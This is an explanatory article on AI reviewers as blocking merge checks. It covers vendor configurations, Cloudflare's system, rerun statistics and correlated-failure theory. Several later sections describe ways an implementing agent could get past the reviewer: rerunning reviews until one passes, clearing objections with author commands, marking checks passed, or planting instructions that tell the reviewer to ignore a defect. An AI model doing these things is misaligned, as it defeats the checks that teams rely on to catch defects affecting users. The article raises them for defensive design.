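# AI code review as a blocking check, and the defects that author and reviewer both miss

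## What it means for an AI reviewer to block a change

In AI code review, a language model examines a proposed change to a program before the change is merged into the main code. The model may only leave comments, with a person deciding what to do about them. Some teams instead let the model decide whether the change can be merged. It can then fail by letting a defect through or by blocking a change that has nothing wrong with it. When a model also wrote the change, the writer and reviewer may make the same mistake.

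### One change, from edit to merge

A hypothetical online shop, written in Python, gives customers one loyalty point for every ten euros they spend. The old code drops fractions, so an order of €26 earns two points. The owner wants points rounded to the nearest whole number instead, with halves rounded up, so that €25 and €26 both earn three points. An AI coding agent, which is a language model that works in a loop with tools to open files, edit them and run commands, takes the job. The implementer of a change is whoever writes it, whether an agent or a person.

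The implementer changes one line so that the code calls `round`, Python's built-in rounding function, instead of cutting off the fraction. It also adds three tests, short programs that run the new code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected answer. In these tests, €24 should give 2 points, €26 should give 3 and €35 should give 4. The implementer then opens a pull request (GitLab calls it a merge request), a set of code changes proposed for review before they join the main code. The pull request has a title, a description ("points now round to the nearest whole number, halves up") and a diff, which lists the lines removed and added.

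Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic building, testing and checking of each proposed change. A server builds the program, runs all the old and new tests, and starts a static analyser, which searches code for known fault patterns without running it. When these steps have succeeded, the reviewing agent starts. This is an AI system that reads a change, may search the repository (the project's files and their history) or run code, and reports findings or a verdict. The shop has configured its hosting platform to make the agent's approval a blocking check, one that must succeed before anyone can merge the change. An advisory check would only have commented. The agent approves, and the change merges into the main code because every check has passed.

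The code is wrong because Python's `round` rounds halves to the nearest even whole number instead of always rounding them up, so 3.5 becomes 4 but 2.5 becomes 2. A customer who spends €25 gets two points instead of three, and customers who spend €45 or €65 also get one point too few. The only test with a half in it used €35, where both rules give four points.

### What review is for, and what an agent does differently

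Catching slips like this is the best-known purpose of code review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) adds that reviewers enforce coding standards, mentor junior contributors and spread knowledge of how the system fits together. Much of this concerns maintainability, or how easily the next person can understand and change the code. A colleague reading the shop's change might have asked whether the rounding rule belongs in one shared function, since invoices need it too, although no customer would notice the difference. That colleague would also learn how loyalty points work, a benefit that is lost if only an agent reads the change, however good its findings are.

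Code had to pass review before work could proceed long before AI. In the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976, a moderator led a small team through the code, and work could not move on until the team had verified every correction. Fagan reported that inspections could find most errors before testing, in some cases up to 80%. Open-source projects later dropped the meetings and reviewed changes by email, leaving the decision to a maintainer. GitHub, launched in 2008, popularised the pull request, which brought discussion and automatic checks together. Kamalı and colleagues cite one study of GitHub projects in which 75% required peer review of every contribution, and another in which over 90% had set up CI. Many teams came to require a successful build and passing tests before a person looked at the change, which left people free to judge its design, its clarity and whether it met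 the requirements.

A test checks something that somebody thought of in advance. Unless the test itself is unreliable, it gives the same result every time it runs on the same code. A static analyser checks more broadly, but still by rule. Somebody has described a fault pattern, such as the use of a value that may be missing, and the analyser reports every match. Such rules are useful; when Google built the analyser FindBugs into its review process, developers resolved over 1,000 of the issues it flagged. But neither tool would have caught the shop's error unless somebody had written a test with €25 in it or a rule against `round`.

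A reviewing agent needs no such rule. It can read "halves up" in the description, read the line of code and report the mismatch, even in a case that nobody foresaw. But its output is a judgement, and it can vary between runs. A language model produces text by drawing one fragment after another from a probability distribution, usually with some randomness, so the agent can approve a change on one run and object to it on the next. It also chooses which files to open, and may miss a problem if it never opens the relevant file. Developers often rerun an unreliable test until it passes. If they do the same with a reviewing agent, they are collecting judgements until they get a favourable one.

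In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on CRBugBench, a set of review tasks they built around bugs that people had found and fixed in real projects. Each agent worked in an isolated copy of the repository, with history only up to the change. It received the title, description and diff, had restricted internet access, and was not told that the change contained a bug. It returned a list of findings ranked by severity. The agents spent most of their turns, the steps of the loop, reading and searching. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, ran code in 9.7% of its turns, and half of its runs ended by turn 35. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 6.9% and turn 17. That is roughly three executions in a typical run for Opus 5 and one for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent may therefore judge what `round(2.5)` returns by reading the code and relying on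 what the model has learned about Python, even though it could run the code.

In their scoring, Yang and colleagues used the majority decision of three models to determine whether a finding matched the known bug, partly because a single model's judgements are unstable. A team that runs one reviewing agent once per change lacks this safeguard. The team must also decide whether every finding should block a merge or only those that the agent ranks as severe.

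### Four outcomes, and who pays for the errors

A blocking check gives one of two answers about a change that either has a defect or does not, which makes four cases.

| | The check approves | The check blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The change is correct | Correct pass | False block |
| The change contains a defect that the check should catch | False pass | Correct block |

A missed defect is a false pass only if the agent should have caught it. If the shop had set up its agent to look only for security flaws, the rounding error would not count as that agent's false pass. An agent can also block a defective change by accident. If it had stopped the loyalty change because of a security flaw that does not exist, the verdict would be recorded as a success, but customers would still lose their points after the implementer addressed the supposed flaw.

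Recall is the share of known defects that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of its findings, or of its blocks, that are correct. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 pull requests contain a defect, and the check blocks 70 of those along with 90 of the 900 correct ones. Its recall is 70%, and the precision of its blocks is 70 out of 160, or about 44%. If only 20 of the 1,000 contained a defect and the check still blocked 70% of defective changes and 10% of correct ones, it would make 14 correct blocks and 98 false ones, and precision would drop to 12.5%. The share of mistaken blocks therefore rises as the incoming code improves, even if the reviewer stays the same. A precision figure from one team is a poor guide to precision on another unless the two have similar defect rates.

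A false pass causes the implementer no immediate trouble, but the shop's customers lose points, support staff answer the complaints, and weeks later an engineer has to find a one-line mistake in code that everyone assumed had been checked. The approval may also do harm if people skim a change they would otherwise have read closely. Kamalı and colleagues list over-reliance on AI output among the known problems.

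A false block immediately and visibly affects the implementer and whoever is waiting for the change. Someone has to read the objection, work out that it is unfounded and override it. If the implementer is an agent, it may instead keep rewriting correct code until the reviewer approves, and introduce a real defect in the process. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and in which pull requests took longer on average to close. That study concerns comments, which developers can ignore, whereas a false block stops the merge until someone deals with it. Since the people affected by false blocks can often loosen the check, it is likely to drift somewhat towards approving more, and users, who have no say in the settings, would bear the consequences.

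### When the reviewer has the same thing wrong

Suppose the implementer in the example wrote `round` because it had Python's rule down as the one that children learn at school, and the reviewing agent approved because it had the rule down the same way. If a pair of agents makes and misses mistakes of this kind regularly, it has a shared blind spot: a class of defects that the implementer tends to introduce or overlook and that the reviewer also tends to miss. A single joint miss is weak evidence of one, because any two imperfect checkers will sometimes miss the same bug by chance. (How often they do is not simply the product of their separate miss rates, unless the misses are independent.)

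The rounding rule is an illustration, and it is well documented. Problems seem more likely with the behavior of an obscure library, or with a convention that exists only inside one company. When Yang and colleagues examined failed reviews, they found agents that had not accounted for how an external library behaves, and agents that had trusted a misleading description or code comment. These cases show that reviewers miss the kind of defect that a shared blind spot would include, but because the tasks test only the reviewer, they don't show that the same model would have made the mistake as implementer.

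The misplaced trust in descriptions may also let an error pass from implementer to reviewer. According to the shop's pull request, halves now round up. A reviewer that accepts this claim without checking it against the code picks up the implementer's mistake from the text, whatever it knows about Python. This can happen in same-model review, where the model that wrote the code also reviews it, and in cross-model review, where a different model does, because a different model may well know the rounding rule but still reads the same description.

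### Two meanings of "adversarial review"

Teams that distrust an easy approval sometimes turn to adversarial review, a term that covers two different jobs. In one, the reviewer is told to assume that the change is broken and look for how it breaks. Given this instruction, an agent reviewing the loyalty change might try €25 by hand. Teams hope this will raise recall, but an agent told to find faults may report one that doesn't exist and block a correct change.

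The other job is to attack a reviewer's findings. An agent tries to refute each objection, and only those that survive reach the implementer or count towards a block. This should raise precision, at the risk of discarding correct findings. If one agent reports that `round` turns 2.5 into 2, and the agent attacking that report assumes the school rule of rounding halves up, it may reject the only correct objection. A result about fault-finding prompts therefore can't be used to predict what happens when one agent attacks another's report, even where both go by the same name.

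### How much code models now write

Defects that author and reviewer both miss would matter less if people still wrote most code or had time to read all of it. The laboratories' own figures suggest that people no longer write most of the code at some of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure counts lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Its leadership had publicly estimated 90% or more, but that estimate included scripts and experimental code.

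Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing gives a later figure. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define "contribution", and that Anthropic concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Part of the rise from 80% to 90% may therefore come from a change in what the company counts. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these figures, because they advertise a coding agent it sells.

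Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next '26*, said that 75% of Google's new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* puts the share at 25% in October 2024. The 75% figure is also a company's count of its own work, and Pichai gives no method for it. By October 2026 he was calling the number "meaningless", saying that AI now influences every part of the code Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Shares reported elsewhere were much lower, but they are old by the standards of this field. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft had given a figure of about 30% in April 2025, and that a study in *Science* had put AI's share of Python functions on GitHub in the United States at about 29%.

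None of these percentages measures how much code is merged without a person reading it, and Google's figure explicitly covers code that engineers approved. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also says that human review has become a new bottleneck. Yang and colleagues describe the resulting temptation to build a "lights-off" software factory, in which AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision.

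An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes at Anthropic before they can merge, though the company does not say whether an unfavourable review blocks them. Claude writes most of the code, so in much of this review the author and reviewer must be the same model or different versions of it. Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But it attributes that code to its engineers, so the analysis mainly measures how well Claude catches human mistakes. It does not report what share of Claude's own bugs the reviewer would have caught, or how many correct changes it would have held up.

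## How a reviewing agent is connected to the pipeline

A reviewing agent cannot block a merge by itself. It produces a list of findings, other software turns the list into a check result, and the hosting platform enforces that result only if an administrator has configured it to. A team can therefore have a capable reviewer whose findings never block a merge. Even when a finding does block one, the implementer may have several ways to bypass the block.

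### From a push to a list of findings

A review starts when someone opens a pull request on the hosting platform, marks a draft as ready, adds a commit (a saved set of edits), or asks for a review in a comment. The reviewer from Sentry, an error-monitoring company, runs when a pull request opens or leaves draft status, and again on every later commit, according to Sentry's manual, *Code Review*. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes the reviewer that Anthropic sells to other companies. Customers can set it for each repository to run once when a pull request opens, after every push of new commits, or only on request. GitHub's own reviewer, Copilot, runs only on request unless an administrator turns on automatic reviews, according to GitHub.

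Products differ in what they then give the agent to read. Sentry sends its AI provider only the file names, the diff and the pull request's description, while Anthropic has its agents examine the change in the context of the whole codebase. For the online shop with the rounding bug, a reviewer with only the diff and description could notice that `round` doesn't round halves up, but it couldn't discover that the invoice module follows another rule. In June, GitHub (2026) described an option that lets administrators keep chosen paths out of what Copilot reads. Most products also add instructions from files in the repository. Anthropic, for example, puts `REVIEW.md` into every agent's prompt as the highest-priority instruction.

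The agent needs permission to read the code and post its findings. Sentry asks for read and write access to pull requests and checks. Anthropic uses read access to the code and write access to pull requests and checks, but customers grant broader permissions at installation because other Claude features share the same app. Copilot works in a temporary development environment, where the repository's administrators can configure tools for it and limit which internet domains it can reach.

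The raw findings usually pass through a filter. At Anthropic, several agents search in parallel for different classes of problem, and a verification step checks each candidate against how the code behaves. The system then removes duplicates and sorts the rest into three levels. "Important" means a bug that the author should fix before merging, "nit" means a minor issue, and "pre-existing" means a bug that was in the code before this change. Without the last label, an author could have to fix someone else's old bug to get an unrelated change past a blocking check. Teams can redefine "important" in `REVIEW.md`, for example to cover only errors that would leak data or break behavior.

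### From findings to a binding result

On GitHub, each automated check ends with a conclusion attached to one commit. GitHub's *Status checks* lists eight possible conclusions, including success, failure, neutral, skipped and timed out. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, success, skipped and neutral all satisfy a required check. A reviewing agent can therefore report a serious bug but conclude "neutral", and its check won't block the merge.

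Qodex's *Check Run and merge gating*, from a small vendor, documents an unusually explicit policy for getting from findings to a conclusion. A team opts in to blocking with three lines in a configuration file:

```yaml
pr_review:
  block_pr_merge: true
  block_on_severity: critical
```

The policy amounts to this:

```text
run the review on the latest commit

if the review was skipped or failed:      conclusion = neutral
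else if block_pr_merge is false:          conclusion = neutral
else if any verified finding is at or
        above block_on_severity:          conclusion = failure
else:                                     conclusion = success

post the conclusion as the check "Qodex review"
```

A finding counts as verified only if the system could confirm it. If the diff merely suggests a bug, the finding appears as a comment and cannot block, because Qodex thinks blocking on unconfirmed findings would destroy developers' trust faster than missing a bug would.

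A failure conclusion does not block a merge on its own. An administrator must also add a rule to the branch that holds the main code, naming "Qodex review" as a required status check. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains that once such a rule is active, nobody can merge until every required check has passed, except people, teams or apps that the administrator has allowed to bypass it. If the team sets `block_pr_merge` but forgets the branch rule, developers see a failed check but can still merge. If it adds the rule but leaves `block_pr_merge` off, the required check always passes.

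### Comments, requests for changes and required checks

An agent can express the same objection in three forms, with different effects on GitHub.

| Form of the objection | Effect on the merge | Ways past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comment | None | None needed |
| Review requesting changes | Where the repository requires approving reviews, blocks until that reviewer approves | Anyone with write permission can dismiss the review |
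| Failed required status check | Blocks until the check passes on the latest commit | A new run that passes, a bypass permission, or a passing status from another source if the rule accepts any source |

An agent's approval can matter as much as its objection. Many repositories require a set number of approvals before a merge, and until recently Copilot's reviews did not count towards it. In September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that they can count if an administrator allows it. If a repository requires one approval and Copilot supplies it, a change can merge without a person reading it. An administrator can limit which file paths Copilot may approve, and a repository can also require approval from a named team for changes to certain files. A company could use either setting to require a person's approval for payment code while letting an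 agent approve changes to help pages.

### What the products do by default

None of the products discussed here blocks a merge on an AI finding unless the customer changes a setting or builds something extra. Copilot leaves comments by default, and its approvals are off. Qodex's check is advisory until a team opts in. Anthropic's check always concludes "neutral", so it cannot block a merge even if an administrator makes the check required. Its output does include a machine-readable count of findings at each level, so a team that wants a blocking check can write a CI step that fails when there are any important findings. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* also says that the product will not approve pull requests and leaves that decision to people.

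CodeRabbit, a company that sells an AI reviewer, has a built-in blocking feature called Automatic Approvals, which is off by default. When a team turns it on, the agent requests changes if it has blocking findings and approves once its requirements are met. Any actionable finding blocks unless the team sets a minimum severity of "major" or "critical". A separate feature checks each change against rules that the team writes in plain language, such as a ban on logging personal data. By default, breaking a rule only produces a warning. It blocks the change only if the team has set that rule to "error" and turned on Automatic Approvals. If the agent lacks the information to tell whether a change follows a rule, it reports "inconclusive", which does not block.

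GitHub's separate Code Quality feature can block a pull request, but only because of results from CodeQL, a static analyser, or a drop in test coverage. GitHub's *Setting code quality thresholds for pull requests* says administrators cannot base a threshold on the feature's AI findings.

Sentry creates a check on GitHub but advises customers to keep it optional, because a required check would stop merges whenever the service had an outage and might clash with a future setting that lets individual users opt out of review. The manual contradicts itself about the check's results. One passage says the check is neutral when the reviewer finds errors in the code and ends in an error when the service fails or times out. Another says neutral means the service failed or timed out, and findings appear only as comments. In both accounts, the check does not fail when the reviewer finds a bug, so requiring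 it would not stop the bug from merging. If the first account is right, a required check would still block merges during an outage. Sentry plans to remove the product on December 8, 2026.

On GitLab, Sentry only posts comments. Sentry reports that GitLab has no equivalent of the interface that outside services use to post checks on GitHub, so a team on GitLab cannot make Sentry's review a required check. An AI reviewer may still be able to block a merge there through GitLab's approval rules, which Gubitosa (2026) describes as the equivalent control in *Bring agentic code review to your existing PR workflow*, a CodeRabbit guide.

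Vendors generally advise customers to try a check before enforcing it. Gubitosa suggests letting the agent post its check without requiring it until the rate of false alarms settles, and having senior engineers classify a sample of its findings as right, wrong or debatable. GitHub's rulesets have an "evaluate" mode that records which pull requests a rule would have blocked. Such a trial is much better at revealing false blocks than false passes, because developers see the agent's objections and can contest them, while nobody is looking at the changes on which it reported nothing.

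### Cloudflare's blocking reviewer

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for other companies' websites, built a reviewer that does block merges on GitLab. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (Cloudflare, 2026) reports that the company's engineers first gave a diff to a single model and asked it to find bugs. They got vague suggestions, reports of nonexistent syntax errors, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

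Cloudflare's system starts up to seven specialised reviewers, covering security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's internal engineering rules, and `AGENTS.md`, a file that tells coding agents how a project works. Each reviewer can search the repository and has a narrow prompt listing what to report and what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, should report passwords written into the code but not theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare considers the instructions about what to ignore the most valuable part of the prompts. Reviewers label each finding "critical" (it will cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it), "warning" (a measurable regression or concrete risk), or "suggestion" (a possible improvement).

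A further agent, the coordinator, collects the findings. It merges duplicates, drops those it considers speculative or false, and opens the source code when it is unsure. The company reserves its most capable models for this job, which at the time were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and uses cheaper ones for the specialists. The coordinator then applies a fixed set of rules:

| What the coordinator concludes | What the system does |
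| --- | --- |
| No problems, or only suggestions | Approves |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approves with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraws any approval it gave earlier |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production | Requests changes and blocks the merge |

These rules are designed to favour approval. Suppose the system reviewed the shop's loyalty change and a specialist correctly reported that €25 earns two points instead of three. A missing point causes no outage and gives an attacker nothing to exploit, so the finding would probably be a warning. The system would approve the change with a comment, and the bug would reach customers unless someone acted on the comment. A blocking check can therefore have much lower recall than the agent it is built on.

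Ordinary code, not a model, first sorts pull requests by size to decide which agents review them. A change of up to 10 lines in no more than 20 files gets one general reviewer and a coordinator running on a cheaper model. A change of up to 100 lines gets four agents. Larger changes get all seven specialists, as does any change to files whose paths suggest a link to security. This saves money on spelling corrections, but a one-line change like the one that caused the shop's bug could also get only the lightest review. The system also removes some files from the diff before any agent sees it, including most generated code and the lock files that record the exact versions of outside libraries. It keeps database migrations, which change how a database is organised, even when a tool has generated them.

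If a human reviewer comments "break glass", the system approves the change whatever the agents found. Engineers can use this for an urgent repair, or when a bug in the reviewer or an outage at a model provider blocks a change. The system looks for the comment before it starts a review and records each use.

Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests in 5,169 repositories, an average of 2.7 reviews per pull request, because new commits trigger new reviews. Half of the reviews finished within 3 minutes and 39 seconds. The average review cost $1.19, and 99% cost less than $5. At that average, the month's reviews cost about $156,000, or a little over $3 per pull request. Anthropic says reviews by its own product average $15 to $25 and take 20 minutes. The prices are not strictly comparable, since Cloudflare runs one of the models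 on its own platform and counts it as free.

The agents reported 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. Cloudflare writes that its security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but the code-quality reviewer's share, calculated from Cloudflare's own table, was 8.6%. The table shows 7,425 critical findings across the seven specialists. This is not the number of blocked pull requests, because one change can have several critical findings and later reviews repeat any that remain unfixed. It is also unclear whether Cloudflare counted findings before or after the coordinator filtered them.

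Engineers used the "break glass" override 288 times, on 0.6% of pull requests, and Cloudflare says it is proudest of this figure. The figure is hard to interpret without the number of blocks. If the system had blocked 5% of pull requests, or about 2,400, then 288 overrides would equal 12% of the blocks. Some overrides may also have been for urgent repairs or outages rather than mistaken objections. An engineer facing a false block could instead argue with the agent or rewrite correct code until it approved, and neither would count as an override. So the figure shows that engineers seldom needed the override, but it isn't a false-block rate. It also doesn't measure false passes, because nobody overrides an approval to report a bug that the agents missed.

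The company does not present the system as a replacement for human review. It reports that the agents regularly struggle to judge whether a change takes the architecture in the right direction, to check whether other systems still work after an interface changes, and to catch bugs that depend on the timing of events.

### When the service fails

An agent can't review a change when its model provider is overloaded or offline, so someone has to decide whether the check should then let the change through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Anthropic's and Qodex's reviewers both fail open, reporting a neutral result when a review crashes. This keeps an outage from stopping all work, but it also means that a change can pass a required check without any agent having read it. Anthropic's reviewer does not retry automatically, so someone has to notice the failure and request another run.

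CodeRabbit fails closed in this respect, because a failed or cancelled review never leads to an approval. Changes it deliberately skips, such as drafts or changes too large to review, also stay unapproved by default, but a team can choose to have them approved. The largest changes could then pass without review. If the team has told the agent to ignore every file that a pull request changes, the agent can approve it without reading any of the code. GitHub's Code Quality rule, which applies to CodeQL's results, also fails closed. According to GitHub, it blocks when the analysis fails for any reason, including when the customer has used up its budget for CI minutes.

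A team can produce either behavior by accident through the way it writes its CI configuration. If a condition in the configuration skips a job, GitHub reports the job as successful, so a required review that runs only under certain conditions passes whenever they aren't met. But if a path filter skips the whole workflow, the check stays pending and blocks the change.

Cloudflare tries to keep the review running. Most specialists have five minutes to finish, and the whole group has 25. If a model is overloaded, the system switches to an older one from the same family, for example from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6. Developers still get a review, but the older model may miss defects that the usual one would catch, and its approval has the same effect.

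### Who can overrule or instruct the reviewer

False blocks are unavoidable, so every workable system needs a way to overrule the agent, and it matters whether the implementer can use it alone. By default, CodeRabbit lets a pull request's author post a command that resolves the agent's objections and can approve the change, even if the agent has not finished reviewing the latest commit. Administrators can disable this for authors or set risk limits that the command cannot bypass. CodeRabbit also lets people tick a box to ignore failed checks of the team's own rules, unless the team restricts this to the change's requested reviewers. At Cloudflare, if a developer replies "won't fix" to a finding, the agent treats it as resolved. If the developer replies "I disagree", the coordinator reads the argument and either accepts it or replies with a counterargument.

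These arrangements make sense when the author is an engineer who will answer for the decision. When the implementer is an agent that can post comments, it may be able to use the same commands to clear objections to its own work. According to GitHub, any person or program with write permission can also set the state of any status check in a repository. An agent with that permission could mark the required review as passed without clearing the objections, unless an administrator has set the rule to accept results only from the reviewer's app.

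The implementer may also be able to change what the reviewer looks for. Copilot reads its instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, which GitHub presents as a convenient way for a team to test new instructions in the pull request that introduces them. But a pull request could also add a line telling Copilot to ignore rounding, and Copilot would review the rounding change under that instruction. An agent might add such a line without intending to evade review, for example while tidying the project's guidance files. A team can guard against this by requiring a person to approve any change to those files. CodeRabbit protects at least one setting from such changes, since the configuration in a pull request's own branch cannot restore the author's power to approve. Any other text in a change, including code comments and the description, can also mislead the reviewer.

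### Whether a new commit gets a new review

An approval applies to the code as it stood when the reviewer read it. If the implementer adds a commit afterwards, the merged change may differ from the approved one. On GitHub, required status checks handle this fairly well because they must pass on the latest commit. Approving reviews can remain valid after new commits change the diff, unless a repository turns on the setting that dismisses them. GitHub warns that without this setting, someone can add unapproved content to an approved pull request. Copilot's approvals always lapse after a new commit.

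A new push may not trigger a new review. According to GitHub, Copilot reviews a pull request only once unless an administrator selects "Review new pushes". Anthropic has a similar setting and charges for each review, so a team that reviews every push pays several times for one pull request. Just before it approves a pull request, CodeRabbit checks that nobody has added a commit in the meantime.

### Running the review again

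An agent's judgement can vary between runs, so a team also needs a rule for repeated reviews of unchanged code. Suppose each independent run catches a certain defect with probability 0.7. A single run then lets the defect through 30% of the time. If the implementer can run the review three times and needs only one pass, the defect is blocked only when all three runs catch it. That happens with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so the defect gets through about 66% of the time.

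The products make repeated runs easy. Someone with access to the repository can ask for another review from Anthropic by posting a comment. When Qodex reviews the same commit again, it updates the existing check instead of adding a second one, so a pass replaces the earlier failure. There are good reasons to allow this, because a second run often clears a false block. Suppose a run wrongly blocks a correct change 10% of the time. The policy for combining runs then changes both kinds of error:

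| Policy | Defective changes that pass | Correct changes that stay blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run decides | 30% | 10% |
| One pass in three is enough | 65.7% | 0.1% |
| At least two of three must pass | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must pass | 2.7% | 27.1% |

Every row except the first assumes that runs are independent, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same code each time. An agent might instead catch the same 70% of defects on every run and never catch the other 30%. Repeating the review would then change nothing, and 30% of defective changes would pass under every policy in the table. Real agents probably fall between these two extremes, so with three attempts allowed, between 30% and 65.7% of defects would pass. For the same reason, a majority vote would help less than the table indicates.

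Cloudflare's system limits the problem by giving the coordinator its previous review, including the status of each finding, when a developer pushes new commits. The coordinator must repeat any finding that remains unfixed, so a defect caught in one run should stay on the list until someone fixes or dismisses it, even if the specialists miss it in the next run. This depends on the coordinator, a language model, correctly identifying whether the new code has fixed the defect.

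## Why the misses of two checks do not simply multiply

If a team adds a second check after its reviewing agent, that check usually does worse on the defects the agent missed than on other defects, because some defects are hard for almost any reviewer to spot. So if each check misses 31% of defects overall, the share that gets past both is usually higher than 0.31 × 0.31, or about 9.6%. Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if the second check does as well on the defects that got past the first as it does on any others.

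### A thousand defects and two checks

Suppose 1,000 defects reach review at the online shop. In 700 of them, the mistake is visible in the change itself, such as a condition written the wrong way round. Spotting the other 300 takes knowledge from outside the change, such as how a payment library treats an expired card. A reviewing agent that reads the diff misses 10% of the visible defects and 80% of the outside-knowledge defects. In total, it misses 70 + 240 = 310 defects, or 31%.

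The shop then adds a second reading agent with the same strengths and weaknesses. Of the defects that got past the first agent, the second misses 7 of the 70 visible ones and 192 of the 240 outside-knowledge ones. So 199 defects, or 19.9%, get past both agents, about twice the rate given by multiplying their miss rates.

The second agent is as good as the first, but the defects it reviews are harder to catch. Outside-knowledge defects were 30% of the original 1,000 but are 77% of the 310 that the first agent missed. The second agent misses 199 of those 310, or 64%, although it would miss only 31% of a fresh batch with the original mix.

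Suppose the shop had instead paid for a trial run, which executes the changed program with the real payment library. It exercises only some paths through the code, so it misses 40% of the visible defects, but it misses only 10% of the outside-knowledge defects. Its overall miss rate is also 31% (280 + 30 out of 1,000), but only 52 defects get past both the reading agent and the trial run.

| | Defects | Missed by one reading agent | Missed by two reading agents | Missed by a reading agent and the trial run |
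| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible in the change | 700 | 70 | 7 | 28 |
| Need outside knowledge | 300 | 240 | 192 | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | 310 | 199 | 52 |

A buyer who knew only the overall miss rates could not tell the second reading agent from the trial run, although one leaves almost four times as many defects as the other. A vendor's recall figure for its reviewer is therefore a poor guide to what the reviewer would add to a team's existing checks.

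### The formula

Write m_A(x) for the chance that check A misses defect x, and m_B(x) for the chance that check B misses it. E[…] means the average over all defects, with common defects counting for more than rare ones. Then

```text
E[m_A m_B]  =  E[m_A] E[m_B]  +  Cov(m_A, m_B)
```

The left side is the share of defects that both checks miss. E[m_A] and E[m_B] are the overall miss rates, 31% each in the example, so their product is the naive estimate of 9.6%. The covariance, Cov(m_A, m_B), corrects that estimate. For each defect, A's chance of missing it minus A's average gives one difference, and the same subtraction for B gives another. The covariance is the average product of these two differences over all defects. It is positive if the checks tend to do badly on the same defects, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly.

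With two reading agents, each agent's miss rate is 49 percentage points above its average on outside-knowledge defects and 21 points below it on visible ones. The covariance is therefore 0.3 × 0.49² + 0.7 × 0.21² = 0.1029. Adding this to 0.0961 gives the 19.9%. With the trial run as the second check, the covariance is −0.0441, so the total is 5.2%.

The formula assumes that, for any given defect, whether one check misses it does not change the other's chance of missing it. Two agents that work separately might satisfy this assumption. If the second agent can read the first one's approval and tends to trust it, the assumption fails and more defects could get through than the formula predicts.

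When the same agent does both checks, the covariance becomes the variance of m_A, which measures how much the agent's chance of a miss differs from one defect to the next. Repeated runs are independent only if that variance is zero, that is, if the agent is equally likely to miss every defect. For a given overall miss rate, the more the chance of a miss varies between defects, the fewer new defects a rerun catches on average.

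### Where the theory comes from

Reliability engineers worked this out while studying N-version programming, decades before anyone reviewed code with a language model. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The idea came from hardware, where a spare component can cover for one that has worn out. If the versions fail rarely and independently, two of them should almost never fail on the same input.

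Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked when that independence holds. They considered all the programmers who might have written the program, and defined θ(x) as the share whose version would fail on input x. If a project picks two programmers at random, both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². The overall rate of joint failure is the average of θ², which exceeds the square of the average of θ by the variance of θ. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the versions fail independently only if θ is the same for essentially every input. They thought this unlikely in most applications.

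Their illustration uses two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If we choose the condition at random and toss both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give, even though neither coin influences the other. Similarly, two programmers who have never met or read the same textbook can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others.

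Making each version more reliable does not remove the problem. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which no programmer's version fails on about 99% of inputs, and at most a tenth of the versions fail on the worst ones. A single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions cuts the failure rate about 100-fold, whereas independence predicts a cut of more than 100,000-fold. To get below one failure in a billion, the system would need seventeen versions instead of five. (They chose the distribution because it seemed reasonable, not because anyone had measured it.)

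They also found that if more than half of the population fails on an input, adding versions makes a majority failure on that input more likely. The same would happen with outside-knowledge defects if the shop had three reading agents and blocked a change only when at least two objected. Each agent misses 80% of these defects, and the majority would miss about 90%. Across all 1,000 defects, the vote would miss 28.8%, only slightly less than the 31% that one agent misses. Blocking on any single objection would reduce that to 15.4% but add false blocks.

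Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so an input that is hard for one team may be easy for another. How often both programs fail together, compared with independent failures, then depends on the covariance between the teams' difficulty functions, which can be negative, unlike a variance. Littlewood and Miller concluded that different methods reduce joint failures and could in theory make them rarer than they would be if the programs failed independently. They treated a method as a series of decisions and showed that teams who decide differently are likely to produce programs that behave differently.

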